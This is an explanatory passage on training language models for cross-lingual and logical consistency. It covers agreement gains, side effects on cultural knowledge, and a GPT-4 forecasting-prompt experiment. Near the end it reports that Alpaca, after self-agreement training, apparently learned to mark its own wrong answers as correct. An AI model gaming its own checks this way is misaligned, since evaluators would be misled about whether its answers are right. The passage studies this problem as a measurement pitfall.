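Agreement rose for all three models, usually on open-ended questions too, even though the training used only multiple-choice questions. But Llama got worse at following the user's stated nationality and lost almost 8 points on cultural knowledge. A variant of the method with a softer target recovered most of these losses.

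Llama's results illustrate why agreement alone is a poor goal. Resck and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly consistent and still ignore who the user is, for example by giving a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language.

If the user hasn't stated a nationality, giving the same answer in every language may not be desirable. Someone who asks in Korean about a typical breakfast may well want a different answer from someone who asks in Greek. Resck and colleagues accept this and recommend consistency training only when a stated identity settles which culture is relevant. They also warn that a developer could use the same method to impose one culture's answers on everyone.

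The training questions apparently came without a stated identity, as did the prompts used for the agreement figures in the table. However, training also increased agreement when the prompt stated a nationality, which is where the researchers consider variation appropriate. For Llama and Gemma, the average gain in that case was about 0.05, smaller than the gain without a stated identity. No country's share of the answers changed by more than 1.2 points, so the trained models favoured no country much more than before.

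### Does a trained score still measure the same thing?

Before a model is trained for agreement across languages, high agreement suggests that its choice depends more on the question than on the language. After that training, the same score mainly shows that the training worked. It may be weak evidence of other kinds of consistency, since a developer can train for some kinds and not others.

Fluri and colleagues looked for this kind of side effect by changing the prompt, as a simple substitute for training. They told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. The table shows the share of serious violations on each check.

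| Check (GPT-4, 2023) | Original prompt | Prompt about opposites |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Reworded questions | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Results improved on the targeted check, but violations rose on the other two. Those increases may be due to chance, since each comes from only about five extra violations. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 also did worse on reworded questions, but it did better on Bayes' rule. The experiment gives little reason to expect that fixing one kind of inconsistency will fix the rest.

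A consistency score can also rise for the wrong reasons. When Resck and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model, raw agreement rose partly because the model kept repeating one option. Their adjusted score corrects for this repetition, but it would not detect a model that had learned to mark its own wrong answers as correct. Alpaca apparently learned to do this after Li and colleagues trained it to agree with itself.

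Developers who train for consistency therefore need to test the model on things they did not train for, as Resck and colleagues did with nationality and cultural knowledge. These tests still examine only the model's answers. Resck and colleagues leave open whether their training changed the internal representations that cause the disagreement, or only the behaviour that depends on them.
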